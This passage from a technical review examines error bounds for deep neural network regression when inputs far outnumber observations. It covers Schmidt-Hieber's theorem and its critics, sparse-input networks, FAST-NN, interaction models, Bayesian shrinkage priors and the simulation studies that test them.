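The result cannot hold in its present form when d exceeds n, because the class contains every linear function, and some of these generally fit all the responses exactly, as in the genetic example. Schmidt-Hieber's limit on W generally rules out such fits when W is small enough compared with n. So sparse weights are unnecessary for the rate when d is fixed, but some restriction on the first layer is needed when d is large.

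### The dispute over dimension

In a published discussion of Schmidt-Hieber's paper, Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020) questioned whether the theorem overcomes the curse of dimensionality. The theorem bounds the excess risk by C(d) times the rate for all n above some n₀(d), but does not specify C(d) or n₀(d), so both could grow exponentially with d.

Their example is the additive model f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d). In Schmidt-Hieber's class this has two stages. The first computes the d one-variable functions and the second adds them, so t₁ = d. The theorem gives the one-variable rate n^(−2β/(2β+1)) only if we treat the sum as a function of smoothness at least βd, which is valid because a sum is infinitely smooth. But the approximation step requires N to be at least (β_i + 1)^(t_i) at every stage. For the sum, n must therefore be at least of order d^d, which is 10 billion observations when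 there are ten inputs.

Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that the additive model does not need so many observations. As a fix, they suggest adding the terms in pairs over log₂d stages, so that no output at any stage depends on more than two variables.

Schmidt-Hieber replied that a variation of his proof makes the dependence on d linear. He builds a separate network for each f_j, with on the order of N·log N weights and an error of order N^(−β), and adds the outputs. The combined network has on the order of d·N·log N weights and an error of order d·N^(−β). He concludes that the excess risk is at most of order d·n^(−2β/(2β+1))·log³n, provided that d is at most a power of n and the training error is close enough to its minimum. Taken literally, the sketch gives slightly faster than linear growth, because the excess risk involves the squared approximation error, d²·N^(−2β). With the best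 choice of N, the factor is d^1.2 when β = 2. In either case the growth is polynomial, and d^d observations are no longer required.

Both sides discussed a model in which every input is active. If only s of the d functions f_j are nonzero, the second stage has t₁ = s, and the requirement falls from order d^d to order s^s. Schmidt-Hieber's construction then needs only s small networks, and inactive inputs add only a logarithm. For a general function of s interacting inputs, the same condition on N requires n ≥ (β + 1)^(2β+s), regardless of d. This bound is 19,683 for β = 2 and s = 5.

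The objection is therefore correct about the theorem as stated, which leaves C(d) unspecified, but the d^d example shows the effect of active inputs. The reply shows that the error can stay small with many active inputs if they do not interact. The evidence on inactive inputs is the log d in the estimation error, which neither side discussed. Schmidt-Hieber named growing d as a direction for future research.

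### Explicit constants

Jiao, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Deep nonparametric regression on approximate manifolds*, set out to make the constants explicit. Their example of why this matters is a genomic dataset with 801 observations and 20,531 inputs. For a β-smooth function of d inputs, they prove a bound in which the factor in front of the rate grows only as a power of d. When β = 2, it is

excess risk ≤ C·d⁴·n^(−4/(4+d))·log⁸n,

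where C does not depend on d or n.

Two changes to the approximation argument make this possible. The first is a more careful count of the terms of the Taylor polynomial. The second is to let the network be inaccurate in thin strips along the boundaries of the cubes. If the inputs have a density, the strips can be so thin that a new observation almost never falls in one. Requiring accuracy inside the strips as well would make the network 3^d times wider.

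The polynomial factor does not help with inactive inputs directly, because the exponent still contains d. For 801 observations and 20,531 inputs, n^(−4/(4+d)) is about 0.999. (Jiao and colleagues obtain faster rates by assuming that the input vectors lie near a low-dimensional surface, not that f is sparse.)

But their approximation result also applies to g, with s in place of d. For β = 2 and s = 5, the factor in the approximation error is then of order s^β, or 25. By their account, the corresponding factor in Schmidt-Hieber's proof is of order (2e)^s·(β + 1)^s, or about 1.2 million. Their work thus reduces the factor due to the active inputs, but the inactive ones still add weights to a fully connected first layer, with the same effect as in Kohler and Langer's theorem.

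### Limiting the size of the weights

All these bounds depend on the number of weights, so they are not useful for networks with far more weights than observations. An alternative is to limit how large the weights are, but researchers also disagreed about whether this matters. In *Discussion of "Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function"*, Kohler and Langer wrote that they knew of no result in which small weights improve the rate. Schmidt-Hieber answered that gradient training tends to keep weights small, so a realistic theory should control their size.

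Huang, Rosasco and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks*, develop such a theory for functions built in stages. They measure each layer by the square root of the sum of its squared weights, with a small adjustment for the shift constants, and require the product of these values over all layers to be at most B. The network's width must exceed a threshold but has no upper limit.

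A larger budget lowers the approximation error, which falls as a power of B, but raises the estimation error, which is of order B/√n. Balancing the two gives a rate whose exponent depends on the number of variables in each stage and not on d. For a function with s active inputs and one stage, the bound on the excess risk is of order

n^(−2β/(2 + s·(D+1) + 4β)),

where D is the depth, which is 8 for β = 2 and s = 5.

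This is much slower than the minimax rate. In the example, the exponent is 4/55 instead of 4/9. At n = 1,000, the bound is therefore about 0.6, compared with 0.046 at the oracle's rate. With constants set to one, reaching 0.046 would take about 2 × 10^18 observations. Huang and colleagues state that they do not know whether either half of their analysis is sharp, so the slow rate may be due more to the proof than to the networks.

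The error bound can also depend on the number of inputs through their scale. The estimation bound assumes input vectors of length at most one, but a vector of d independent inputs, uniform on [0, 1], has a length of about √(d/3), which is 58 for d = 10,000. Rescaling the vectors to length one shrinks each active input by the same factor, and the first layer needs correspondingly larger weights to compensate. The estimation error then becomes of order B·√(d/n), which is not small when d exceeds n. An error rate whose exponent does not depend on d is therefore not enough to show that a wide network with small weights can ignore thousands of inactive inputs.

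### Minimisers and trained networks

These theorems concern networks that minimise, or nearly minimise, the training error within a specified class. They do not show that gradient descent finds such a network. Schmidt-Hieber sketches a way to address this, using a heuristic argument from the physics of disordered magnets. It suggests that all local minima of the training error lie in a narrow band above the lowest value. If someone proved this for the networks in his theorem, the width of the band would limit how far the training error at a local minimum could exceed the lowest value.

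The trained network would also have to belong to the class. Ghorbani and colleagues examined VGG-19, an image classifier trained on about 1.2 million photographs. About 123 million of its 143 million weights are in fully connected layers, and the weights in the first of these layers are nearly normally distributed, with no sign of sparsity. Schmidt-Hieber replied that pruning, which removes unimportant weights after training, can shrink such layers by about 90 per cent without loss of performance. That would still leave about 12 million weights in VGG-19's fully connected layers, ten times the number of photographs, whereas his theorem requires W to be much smaller than n.

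Fully connected networks avoid this mismatch, but very deep ones may be hard to train. Schmidt-Hieber notes that the best approximation rates for such networks require weights that change discontinuously with the target function, which could make learning unstable. Ghorbani and colleagues also report a single-index function that networks trained by stochastic gradient descent had difficulty learning, although the theorem gives it a fast rate. More recent work analyses networks trained by stochastic gradient descent instead of assuming that a minimiser is available, for example Kohler and Krzyżak's *Rate of convergence of over-parametrized deep neural network regression estimates* (2024).

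## Error rates for neural networks with more inputs than observations

When d exceeds n, a network with an unrestricted first layer can fit every response exactly, so theorists have studied methods that drop inputs. Some penalise the weights attached to each input, some put a sparse selection step in front of the network, and others use a prior that keeps the influence of most inputs close to zero. For several of these methods, the inactive inputs add only a multiple of (log d)/n to the error bound, which is close to the minimax search term. However, the proofs apply to the best fit under each method's criterion, which an algorithm may not find.

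### Penalising the weights of each input

The sparse-input neural network of Feng and Simon minimises

average training loss + λ₀·(sum of squared later-layer weights) + λ·Σ_j [(1 − α)·‖A_j‖₁ + α·‖A_j‖₂].

Here A_j is column j of the first weight matrix, ‖A_j‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, and ‖A_j‖₂ is its length. The last term is the group lasso when α = 1 and the ordinary lasso, which removes single weights, when α = 0. Intermediate values can remove both whole inputs and single weights, so an input that stays in the network may connect to only some of the hidden units.

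Each update with step size η has three parts:

1. Take a gradient step on the training loss and the squared later-layer weights.
2. Move every first-layer weight towards zero by ηλ(1 − α), stopping at zero. This is called soft-thresholding.
3. Apply the group lasso's shrinking step to each column, with the factor 1 − ηλα/‖A_j‖₂.

Suppose that ηλ(1 − α) = 0.04 and ηλα = 0.05, and that a column equals (0.30, −0.05, 0.02) after the gradient step. Soft-thresholding turns it into (0.26, −0.01, 0), and the third step multiplies it by 0.81. Soft-thresholding turns a weaker column, (0.05, −0.04, 0.03), into (0.01, 0, 0), and the third step then sets it to zero because its length is below 0.05. The two extra steps add little computation, so an update takes about as long as in ordinary training.

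The algorithm is guaranteed to reach a critical point, where no small change improves the criterion to first order, but this guarantee is weak. For example, a network whose weights are all zero and whose output equals the mean response is at a critical point, even though it ignores all the inputs.

Feng and Simon's theorem, which assumes the global minimum, covers networks of a fixed size with a smooth S-shaped activation function. It replaces the penalty on the later layers with a cap on their weights. If the best network of this size uses only s inputs, the fitted network's prediction error exceeds that of the best network by at most order

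s^(5/2)·log d/n,

up to powers of log n. The proof has four steps:

- The fitted network minimises the criterion, so its penalised training loss is no higher than that of the best network.
- Noise can distort the comparison between the two networks by at most about √(log d/n) times the distance between their weights. The logarithm arises because the largest of d chance correlations with the noise is of order √(log d/n).
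- If λ is at least twice this level, an inactive column costs more in penalty than it gains by fitting noise. Only errors in the s active columns and the later layers then matter.
- Near the best network, the excess error grows at least as fast as a multiple of the squared distance between the weights. This turns the bound into a multiple of s·λ², where λ² is of order log d/n.

The remaining factor of s^(3/2) comes from the last step, because the proof guarantees the quadratic growth only within a radius of order s^(−3/2) and the bound is inversely proportional to this radius. For the genetic study with 300 subjects, 20,000 genes and five active inputs, s^(5/2)·log d/n is about 1.8 with constants set to one, compared with 0.14 for the minimax search term. Feng and Simon acknowledge that the power of s may be too high.

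The last step also needs two conditions. The local convexity condition requires the expected loss to curve upwards around every best network, in all directions except those of the inactive weights. The identifiability condition requires networks far from every best network to have a clearly higher expected loss, at least when their inactive weights are not too large. Neither the curvature nor this gap in loss may shrink as d grows. The conditions allow for more than one best network, because reordering hidden units, or flipping the signs of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the function unchanged. A network with one hidden layer of four units has 384 equivalent versions.

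However, the theorem's conditions rule out networks with more hidden units than they need to represent f. Suppose f is a network with four hidden units and the analyst fits one with five. If the fifth unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can take any value without changing the function. The loss is flat in these directions, so the convexity condition fails.

The bound also leaves out the approximation error. A network of fixed size cannot approximate every β-smooth function arbitrarily well, so the network would have to grow with n to reach the oracle's rate. But the bound increases at least as fast as m^(9/2), where m is the number of units in the first hidden layer, so doubling m multiplies it by at least 22. The theorem therefore shows that inactive inputs add little to the error for a small network of the right form, but it does not show that the method attains the minimax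 rate for smooth functions.

### Limiting the sum of absolute weights

*Sparse deep neural networks for nonparametric estimation in high-dimensional sparse regression* avoids these conditions, which deep networks rarely satisfy. The method minimises the training error over networks whose absolute weights, summed over all layers, are at most r. For inputs between 0 and 1, the expected excess risk is at most of order

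r·(r/(L − 1))^(L−1)·√(L·log P/n),

up to a factor of log n. Here L is the number of weight matrices and P is the total number of weights, whether or not they are zero. With 10,000 inputs and two hidden layers of 50 units, P is about 500,000. Multiplying the number of inputs by 100 raises the bound by only about 16 per cent.

This theory depends much less on d than the bounds on squared weights in the previous section, because limiting the sum of absolute weights restricts how well a weighted sum of inputs can fit noise. The best fit under that limit puts all the weight on the input with the largest chance correlation, which is of order √(log d/n). When the sum of squared weights is limited instead, spreading the weight across all d inputs fits noise better, and their chance correlations together contribute about √(d/n).

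However, the bound falls only as 1/√n and can grow exponentially with depth. If r/(L − 1) is 5, the factor (r/(L − 1))^(L−1) is 25 for three weight matrices but 3,125 for six. The theorem assumes that f is a network in the class. Sparsity affects the bound only through r, because a function of few inputs may need a smaller total weight.

Li, Gu and Ding (2020), in *The Efficacy of L1 Regularization in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, study networks with one hidden layer, fitted by minimising the average absolute error instead of the squared error. They replace the assumption that f is a network with a smoothness condition on its Fourier transform, which makes the approximation error small for any d. If each hidden unit may use at most s inputs, the excess absolute error is at most of order √(s·log(dn)/n), which is about 0.28 in the worked example with 1,000 observations and 10,000 inputs. But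 the analyst must know s, and Li and colleagues note that the constraint is hard to implement.

They therefore also analyse a cap R on the sum of absolute weights entering each hidden unit, and state a rate of (log n/n)^(1/3) that does not depend on d. This rate appears too optimistic. Their general bound has terms of order log R/R and R/√n, and balancing these gives a slower rate of about n^(−1/4). Any bound must also depend on d, because no method can find even one active input when log d is much larger than n. The proof bounds how well a unit with given weights can fit noise, but choosing the best weights adds a factor of √(log d). With this factor, the rate is about (log d/n)^(1/4).

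### A selection matrix in front of the network

Fan and Gu come much closer to the minimax rate. Their method, FAST-NN, puts a trainable matrix Θ, with one row per input and N columns, in front of a ReLU network g. When the inputs share no common factors, it minimises

(1/n)·Σ_i (y_i − g(T(Θᵀx_i)))² + λ·Σ_j Σ_k ψ(Θ_jk), where ψ(u) = min(|u|/τ, 1).

The function T cuts off values outside a fixed range. For very small τ, the penalty is nearly λ times the number of nonzero entries in Θ. Unlike the lasso, it does not shrink large entries further. An input drops out when its whole row of Θ is zero.

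This design corrects a weakness of Schmidt-Hieber's bound, which multiplies log d by W/n. In FAST-NN, only the entries of Θ connect to inputs. Θ needs s nonzero entries to pass s active inputs on to g, and these add λs to the penalty. Since λ is of order log(dn)/n, finding the active inputs adds about s·log(dn)/n to the error bound, however many weights g has.

The rate involves a ratio γ. For a function built in stages, γ is the smallest ratio β_i/t_i of smoothness to number of variables at any stage, and every β_i must be at least 1. The excess risk is then at most of order

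(log n/n)^(2γ/(2γ+1)) + log d/n + δ_opt,

if d is at least of order n. Here δ_opt is the optimisation error, measured on the penalised criterion.

A function with s active inputs and a single stage has γ = β/s, so the first term has the same exponent as the oracle's rate, 2β/(2β+s). The second term has the same order as the minimax search term, s·log(d/s)/n, because the theorem treats s as a constant. In the worked example, with β = 2 and s = 5, the first term is about 0.11 and the second about 0.009. The first is 2.4 times the oracle's rate, far less than the log³n factor in Schmidt-Hieber's bound.

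The error tends to zero as long as log d grows more slowly than n and the optimisation error vanishes. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the search term stays below the estimation term up to the same limit on log d as in the minimax rate. With n = 1,000 and constants set to one, this limit allows about 10^20 inputs.

The theorem also requires f to be bounded and to change at a bounded rate. The inputs must be weakly correlated, so that the absolute covariances between different inputs add up to at most a multiple of d. The example of 5,000 mildly correlated pairs of genes, which made the constant in Yang and Tokdar's bound enormous, meets this condition. FAST-NN adapts to the support, but the analyst must choose the width of g to suit γ, so the theorem does not show adaptation to unknown smoothness.

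The penalty raises another difficulty for training. The theorem requires τ to be at most 1/(n^c·d) for some constant c, so that entries of Θ smaller than τ have almost no effect on the prediction. Even if c were 1, τ would be at most 10^(−7) in the worked example. The penalty is constant for entries whose magnitude exceeds τ, so its gradient is zero there and does not shrink entries of ordinary size. The theorem does not address this difficulty, because it includes any failure of training in δ_opt.

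FAST-NN can also handle strongly correlated inputs. For example, many genes may rise and fall together because a few unobserved processes drive them. Fan and Gu allow the response to depend on these common factors as well as on the gene-specific variation of a few genes. They give the network several weighted averages of all the inputs, and estimate the weights beforehand because fitting them jointly with the network can give worse results. If the factors affect most inputs, the extra error is of order 1/d. More inputs therefore help to recover the factors, even though f now depends on all the inputs.

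### Interaction models

Fan and Gu's theorem holds the number of active inputs fixed. Bhattacharya, Fan and Mukherjee (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks for Nonparametric Interaction Models with Diverging Dimension*, allow it to grow, but restrict how inputs interact. Their main model is

f(x) = Σ_j f_j(x_j) + Σ_{j<k} f_jk(x_j, x_k),

and they describe extensions to interactions among any fixed number of inputs. The estimator is a sum of small networks, one for each input and one for each pair. The analyst therefore decides in advance that only pairs interact, whereas FAST-NN leaves this open.

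If d grows slowly enough, all the terms may be nonzero and the method needs no penalty. When every term has smoothness β, the excess risk is at most of order

[d·n^(−2β/(2β+1)) + d²·n^(−β/(β+1))]·log^(4.5) n.

For β = 2, d must therefore grow more slowly than n^(1/3), which is about 46 for n = 100,000. The logarithmic factor is about 60,000 at that sample size, so the result describes only how the error changes with n and d.

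The main difficulty in the proof is that approximation errors can add up. If d component networks each have an error of size e, the squared error of their sum is d²e² when the errors align, but only de² when they are uncorrelated. Schmidt-Hieber's sketch for additive models allowed for the worse case, which is why its bound grew slightly faster than d. Bhattacharya and colleagues adjust each pair's network so that its average over either input is almost zero. With uniform inputs, this makes the errors of different components nearly uncorrelated, and the argument extends to other input distributions with bounded density. The bound on the density must not grow with d, which rules out the example of 5,000 correlated pairs.

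If d exceeds n, most terms must be zero. Suppose that s₁ one-input terms and s₂ pair terms are nonzero. The method then adds a penalty proportional to the root-mean-square output of each component network over the observed inputs. This works like a group lasso that removes whole components. Without further conditions, the squared error at the observed inputs is at most of order

s₁·[n^(−2β/(4β+1)) + √(log d/n)] + s₂·[n^(−β/(2β+1)) + √(log d/n)],

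up to powers of log n. Under a condition called restricted strong convexity, this improves to

s₁·[n^(−2β/(2β+1)) + log d/n] + s₂·[n^(−β/(β+1)) + log d/n].

The slow and fast bounds can differ greatly. For ten pair terms, with n = 100,000, d = 10,000 and β = 2, the slow bound is about 0.2 and the fast bound is about 0.006, ignoring logarithms and constants.

Restricted strong convexity requires that errors in the active components do not cancel in the sum. It fails if two inputs are identical, because adding h(x₁) to one component and subtracting h(x₂) from another changes both components but not the prediction. Bhattacharya and colleagues cite a result that, in sparse linear regression, a polynomial-time method needs some condition of this kind to reach the fast rate.

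These bounds apply only to the observed inputs. For new observations, the method splits the data in half, fits the penalised model to the first half, keeps the components whose output exceeds a threshold, and refits them to the second half without a penalty. It then reaches the fast rate, which is minimax up to logarithms, but only if every active component is strong enough to detect. In the example, each would need a root-mean-square size of at least about 0.075. Fan and Gu's theorem has no such requirement, since leaving out a very weak input hardly affects prediction.

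The method also needs much more computation than FAST-NN. With 20,000 genes, its first step fits about 200 million networks, one for each pair of genes.

### Priors that shrink inputs gradually

The Bayesian method of Yang and Tokdar comes close to the minimax rate, but it has to explore different sets of inputs. Castillo and Randrianarisoa (2024), in *Deep Horseshoe Gaussian Processes*, replace the choice of a set with continuous scales. They draw a smooth random function G from a Gaussian process and set

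f(x) = G(b₁x₁, …, b_dx_d).

Each b_j is an inverse lengthscale, as in automatic relevance determination. A value close to zero makes f almost constant in x_j, an effect that Castillo and Randrianarisoa call "freezing of paths". When d is fixed and the support is known, they show that setting b_j = 1/√n for the inactive inputs, rather than exactly zero, is enough to reach the oracle's rate up to logarithmic factors.

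When the support is unknown, each b_j needs a prior distribution that makes very small values common but large ones possible. The horseshoe distribution does both because its density is infinite at zero and has a heavy tail. Each draw comes from the positive half of a normal distribution whose standard deviation is a constant τ times a random, heavy-tailed factor.

The choice of τ matters because the error bound depends on the prior probability of functions close to f. If this probability is e^(−q), the bound on the squared error is at least of order q/n. A function is close to f only if all d − s inactive scales are very small. Under an exponential prior, or a horseshoe prior with fixed τ, each of these scales adds a logarithmic term to q in the proof, so the bound contains a term of order d·log(dn)/n and is useless when d exceeds n.

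Castillo and Randrianarisoa therefore let τ shrink slightly faster than 1/(d²√n). Almost every scale is then tiny from the start, and q comes mainly from the s active inputs, each of which contributes about log(1/τ). The resulting cost is of order s·log(dn)/n, as with a selection penalty. Neither s nor β enters the prior, so the method adapts to both. The squared error is at most of order

C^s·(log n)^(2β(1+s)/(2β+s))·n^(−2β/(2β+s)).

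The theorem allows d to grow like any fixed power of n, and s to grow slightly more slowly than √(log n). Even √(log n) grows very slowly, from 2.6 at n = 1,000 to 3.7 at n = 1,000,000. For β = 2 and s = 5, the logarithmic factor is about 170 at n = 1,000, so the bound is not useful for samples of that size.

The deep version composes several layers of such random functions and covers functions built in stages. The number of inputs may grow only in the first layer, and only that layer's τ has to shrink as d grows. These models have no ReLU units, although they arise as limits of Bayesian networks in which some layers become infinitely wide and others stay narrow.

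Most of the theorems concern a tempered posterior, which raises the likelihood to a power below one and so gives the data less weight. Castillo and Randrianarisoa extend them to the ordinary posterior by adding a particular prior on the noise variance. Both versions apply to the exact posterior, not to the output of a sampling algorithm. Castillo and Randrianarisoa note that existing software can sample from deep Gaussian processes with exponential priors, but the bound for those priors gets worse when d is large.

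*Posterior and variational inference for deep neural networks with heavy-tailed weights* (Castillo and Egels, 2024) applies a similar idea to ReLU networks. Every weight is an independent heavy-tailed variable multiplied by a tiny scale, slightly smaller than exp(−log²n), or about 10^(−21) for n = 1,000. Under a Cauchy prior with this scale, a weight of ordinary size has a probability of roughly 10^(−21), which adds about 48 to q. A normal prior with the same scale would add about 10^41. The heavy tail thus allows a few large weights while the rest stay negligible.

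The tempered posterior reaches the rate n^(−2β/(2β+s)), up to logarithmic factors, even when the network is much larger than necessary, with a width of about √n and a depth slightly greater than log n. The analyst therefore doesn't have to choose the network's size to match s or β. The same holds for a variational approximation that treats the weights as independent and fits a location and a scale for each.

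However, Castillo and Egels hold d fixed in all their theorems. The tiny prior scale suggests that inactive inputs would do little harm while d is at most a power of n, but they do not prove this. Another of their theorems replaces d in the exponent with the Minkowski dimension of the data, which measures how quickly the number of boxes needed to cover the possible input vectors grows as the boxes shrink. That result concerns inputs near a curve or surface, so it does not help with independent inactive inputs.

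### What each method requires

The table gives error bounds up to constants and powers of log n. Li and colleagues bound the absolute error, and Feng and Simon bound the error relative to the best network of a fixed size. "Minimum" means the global minimum of the training criterion.

| Method | What it penalises or shrinks | Error bound | Growth of d | Computation assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse-input network (Feng and Simon) | First-layer weights, singly and by input | s^(5/2)·log d/n | log d below n | Minimum |
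| Absolute-weight limit (*Sparse deep neural networks for nonparametric estimation in high-dimensional sparse regression*) | Sum of all absolute weights | √(log P/n) | log d below n | Minimum |
| At most s inputs per unit (Li and colleagues) | Inputs to each unit, output weights | √(s·log(dn)/n) | log d below n | Minimum |
| FAST-NN (Fan and Gu) | Entries of the selection matrix | n^(−2γ/(2γ+1)) + log d/n | log d below n | Minimum, or add δ_opt |
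| Pair interactions, two-step (Bhattacharya and colleagues) | Output of each component | s₁·[n^(−2β/(2β+1)) + log d/n] + s₂·[n^(−β/(β+1)) + log d/n] | log d below n | Minimum in both steps |
| Horseshoe process (Castillo and Randrianarisoa) | Inverse lengthscales | n^(−2β/(2β+s)) | Power of n | Exact posterior |
| Heavy-tailed weights (Castillo and Egels) | Every weight | n^(−2β/(2β+s)) | Fixed | Exact posterior or best variational fit |

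The theorems therefore prove that error grows logarithmically with the number of inactive inputs for estimators that limit or select inputs by design, provided that the computation succeeds. In Fan and Gu's bound, any failure of the computation enters through δ_opt, which adds directly to the error. In the worked example, δ_opt would have to be well below 0.1 to preserve the rate. An analyst cannot usually check this, because the lowest value of the criterion is unknown. None of these theorems covers a standard network trained by gradient descent without such a penalty or prior.

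## Simulations with many inactive inputs

The theorems on selection penalties leave out constants and assume that training succeeds. Simulations can address both gaps, because the experimenter chooses f and can measure a trained network's excess risk directly. Feng and Simon, and Fan and Gu, compared networks that select or summarise their inputs with plain networks, which have no penalty designed to remove inputs. In both studies, plain networks did poorly when the inputs outnumbered the observations, while the specialised networks came much closer to an oracle network. The main experiments keep the number of active inputs fixed, so they don't test what adaptivity predicts about how the risk changes with that number.

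### What a useful experiment needs

If a network adapts to the active inputs, its error should rise slowly with d and quickly with s, as the minimax rate does. An experiment should therefore vary d with s and n fixed, and vary s with d and n fixed. A flat error curve in d does not by itself show adaptation, because a method that always predicts the mean response has the same error for every d.

The range of d should extend beyond n, because when d is far below n, even a method that uses every input can predict well. For example, if f is linear and the noise variance is σ², ordinary least squares on all d inputs has an excess risk of about σ²·d/n. With 400 inputs and 4,000 observations, this is a tenth of the noise variance.

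The simulations also need two networks for comparison. An oracle network, trained in the same way but only on the active inputs, helps separate the error caused by the inactive inputs from the error in estimating g. A plain network, trained on all d inputs, shows whether the selection step makes any difference. The plain network needs careful tuning too, because a poor choice of width, training time or weight penalty can make it fail for reasons unrelated to inactive inputs.

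### How the error grows with the number of inputs

To check their error bound, Feng and Simon chose a function that a small network can represent exactly:

f(x) = tanh(x₁ + 2x₂ − 3x₃ + 2x₄) + 2·tanh(x₁ − 2x₅ + 2x₆) + tanh(−x₂ − x₃ − x₆) + tanh(x₅ − 0.5x₃ + 0.5x₆).

The function tanh is smooth and S-shaped. Six inputs are active, and all inputs are independent and uniform on [0, 1]. The fitted networks have four hidden units, like f, so the approximation error is zero.

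The first test varied n from 100 to 3,200. According to the theorem, the excess risk should fall in proportion to log n/n. A regression of the logarithm of the excess risk on the logarithm of log n/n should then have a slope of 1, and Feng and Simon estimated 1.03. The algorithm therefore achieved the predicted rate in this example, although it is guaranteed to find only a critical point of the criterion. The weights on the inactive inputs also shrank at about the predicted rate, with a slope of 0.58 instead of 0.5, but only once n reached 400.

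In the second test, Feng and Simon kept n at 200 and varied d from 25 to 400. They regressed the excess risk on d and log d, and estimated coefficients of 0.0003 and 0.031 respectively. They concluded that their rate in d appears tight, meaning that the excess risk grows with log d as the theorem states. But the coefficients are not directly comparable, because d increases by 375 over this range while log d increases by only 2.8. The linear term therefore adds about 0.11 to the excess risk, and the logarithmic term about 0.09.

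The regression can hardly separate the two terms, since d and log d have a correlation above 0.9 over this range. The increase of about 0.2 as d grows sixteenfold is compatible with logarithmic growth but does not establish it. A wider range of d would separate them, because between d = 400 and d = 40,000 the fitted logarithmic term would add 0.14 and the linear term about 12.

The same problem affects the weights on the inactive inputs, which should grow at most like √(log d). Feng and Simon estimated a coefficient of 0.190 for √(log d) and −0.0007 for d. Together, these coefficients imply that the total weight falls by about 0.14 between d = 25 and d = 400. This fall is consistent with an upper bound but is not evidence that the bound is tight.

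The error bound increases more than 500-fold between four and 16 hidden units, but in the simulation with n = 200 and d = 50, the measured excess risk hardly changed over this range. Feng and Simon suggest that the penalty on individual weights turns off the surplus hidden units. Their theorem does not cover this result, because its conditions exclude networks with more hidden units than f needs.

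### Sparse-input, plain and oracle networks

Feng and Simon compared their sparse-input network with several other methods. One was a plain network with one hidden layer and a ridge penalty, which shrinks all weights but removes no inputs. Another was an oracle network of the same kind that received only the six active inputs. They also fitted random forests, which average many decision trees, and a sparse additive model, which adds up one-variable curves and drops the unhelpful ones. They tuned the penalties by cross-validation and repeated each simulation 20 times.

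With 50 inputs and an additive f, the sparse additive model was the best method apart from the oracles, as one would expect. The sparse-input network performed similarly to the oracle network. The plain network and the random forest did poorly, even though only 44 inputs were inactive.

The second function also had 50 inputs, but it involved complex interactions:

f(x) = sin(x₁(x₁ + x₂))·cos(x₃ + x₄x₅)·sin(e^x₅ + e^x₆ − x₂).

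The additive models' error soon stopped falling because they cannot represent interactions. The sparse-input network's error again stayed close to that of the oracles. With enough data, the plain network also had lower error than the additive models, so the inactive inputs did not prevent it from learning.

Feng and Simon varied the two parts of their penalty in a separate experiment with this function, using 250 observations and 50 inputs. The lowest error was 0.009 when the group lasso dominated and 0.010 when the ordinary lasso did. The group lasso also put a larger share of the weight on active inputs.

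The third comparison is the most relevant to high-dimensional regression, because it used 1,000 inputs. Its f was a sum of functions of three or four inputs each:

f(x) = min(x₁, x₂)·cos(1.5x₃ + 2x₄) + e^(x₅ + sin x₄)·x₂ + sin(max(x₃, x₆))·(x₅ − x₁).

The plain network and the random forest did poorly. The sparse-input network and the sparse additive model had similar errors in small samples, and the sparse-input network did better only in larger ones. Feng and Simon explain that a model without interactions can still predict fairly well when n is much smaller than d. With so few observations, being able to represent interactions may help little.

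This experiment compares networks with and without a selection penalty on the same sparse function, and the penalty clearly helps. But it uses only one value of d and one of s, so it does not show how the plain network's error depends on either. It is the closest of these simulations to the interaction models of Bhattacharya and colleagues, whose 2023 paper develops the theory but includes no simulations.

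The sparse-input network could predict well even when it kept many inactive inputs. In one run with the additive function and 2,000 observations, it kept 43 of the 50 inputs, at least 37 of them inactive. The penalty probably reduced the error in that run mainly by keeping the weights on inactive inputs small rather than setting them to zero.

### Inputs that share common factors

Fan and Gu tested a wider range of d, from 100 to 4,000, with 200 repetitions at each value. In their first experiment, five unobserved factors influence all the inputs, and each input also has some variation of its own. The response is a sum of five one-variable functions, one for each factor. They trained the networks on 500 observations and used another 150 to decide when to stop. The oracle network received the factors themselves.

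Their own estimator trains a network on ten weighted averages of the inputs, with weights computed from 50 additional observations without responses. Its error fell as d grew, as their theory predicts. It nearly matched the oracle network at d = 1,000 and slightly outperformed it from d = 2,000. The oracle network is therefore a benchmark, but its error is not a lower limit, because it also has to learn from 500 noisy responses. FAST-NN, which adds the selection matrix, did almost as well, although there was nothing to select.

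The plain network did badly at every d, but this is only indirect evidence about inactive inputs, because every input here carries information about f. On average, the factors account for five-sixths of an input's variance.

One of the other networks helps to explain the failure. It received the principal components of the inputs, which are good estimates of the factors, alongside the d original inputs. It needed only the first few of these, but it did about as badly as the plain network. This is close to a test with inactive inputs, except that the unneeded inputs are strongly correlated with the useful ones.

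The other network started from the same ten averages as Fan and Gu's estimator but continued to adjust their weights during training. It performed nearly as well at small d, but the gap widened as d grew. This network could represent f, since it began with a good summary of the inputs, but fitting thousands of first-layer weights to 500 responses made that summary worse.

Fan and Gu also tried dropout on the inputs, which sets a random share of them to zero at each training step. They used the validation data to choose the share, from none to 90 per cent. Dropout reduced the error considerably, but the error still increased with d once d reached 1,000. Fan and Gu note that dropout discourages a network from relying on a fixed subset of inputs. This suits a factor model, in which any large subset reveals the factors, but it may be less helpful for a sparse f, where the best solution relies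 on a fixed subset.

The second experiment does involve selection. The response depends on four factors and on the individual variation of five inputs, with n = 1,000 and d again between 100 and 4,000. For both a linear and a nonlinear f, FAST-NN clearly outperformed an oracle network that received only the factors, so it must have used at least some of the five inputs. The gap between FAST-NN and an oracle given all nine relevant variables narrowed as d grew.

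Fan and Gu did not include a plain network in this experiment. Their results show that FAST-NN can find a few relevant inputs among thousands, but not how much worse a plain network would do.

The simulated version of FAST-NN is also easier to train than the one in the theorem. The theorem requires a tiny τ, the size above which the penalty no longer shrinks an entry of the selection matrix. Fan and Gu used τ = 0.005, so the penalty could shrink much larger entries than the theorem allows. They also reduced the selection matrix to ten columns. The good results suggest that the method works in practice, but they were not obtained under the theorem's exact settings.

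### Limits on absolute weights and multiplicative noise

*Sparse deep neural networks for nonparametric estimation in high-dimensional sparse regression* tests its limit on the sum of absolute weights with d = 100, s = 5 and n between 50 and 100 observations. The true f is a randomly generated network with ten units per hidden layer, and the noise is small. The prediction error, averaged over 100 repetitions, fell as n grew for networks with two and three layers of weights.

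The method therefore learned something about f with no more observations than inputs. But the experiment keeps d and s fixed and does not compare the method with an oracle or a plain network, so it cannot show how much of the remaining error is due to the 95 inactive inputs.

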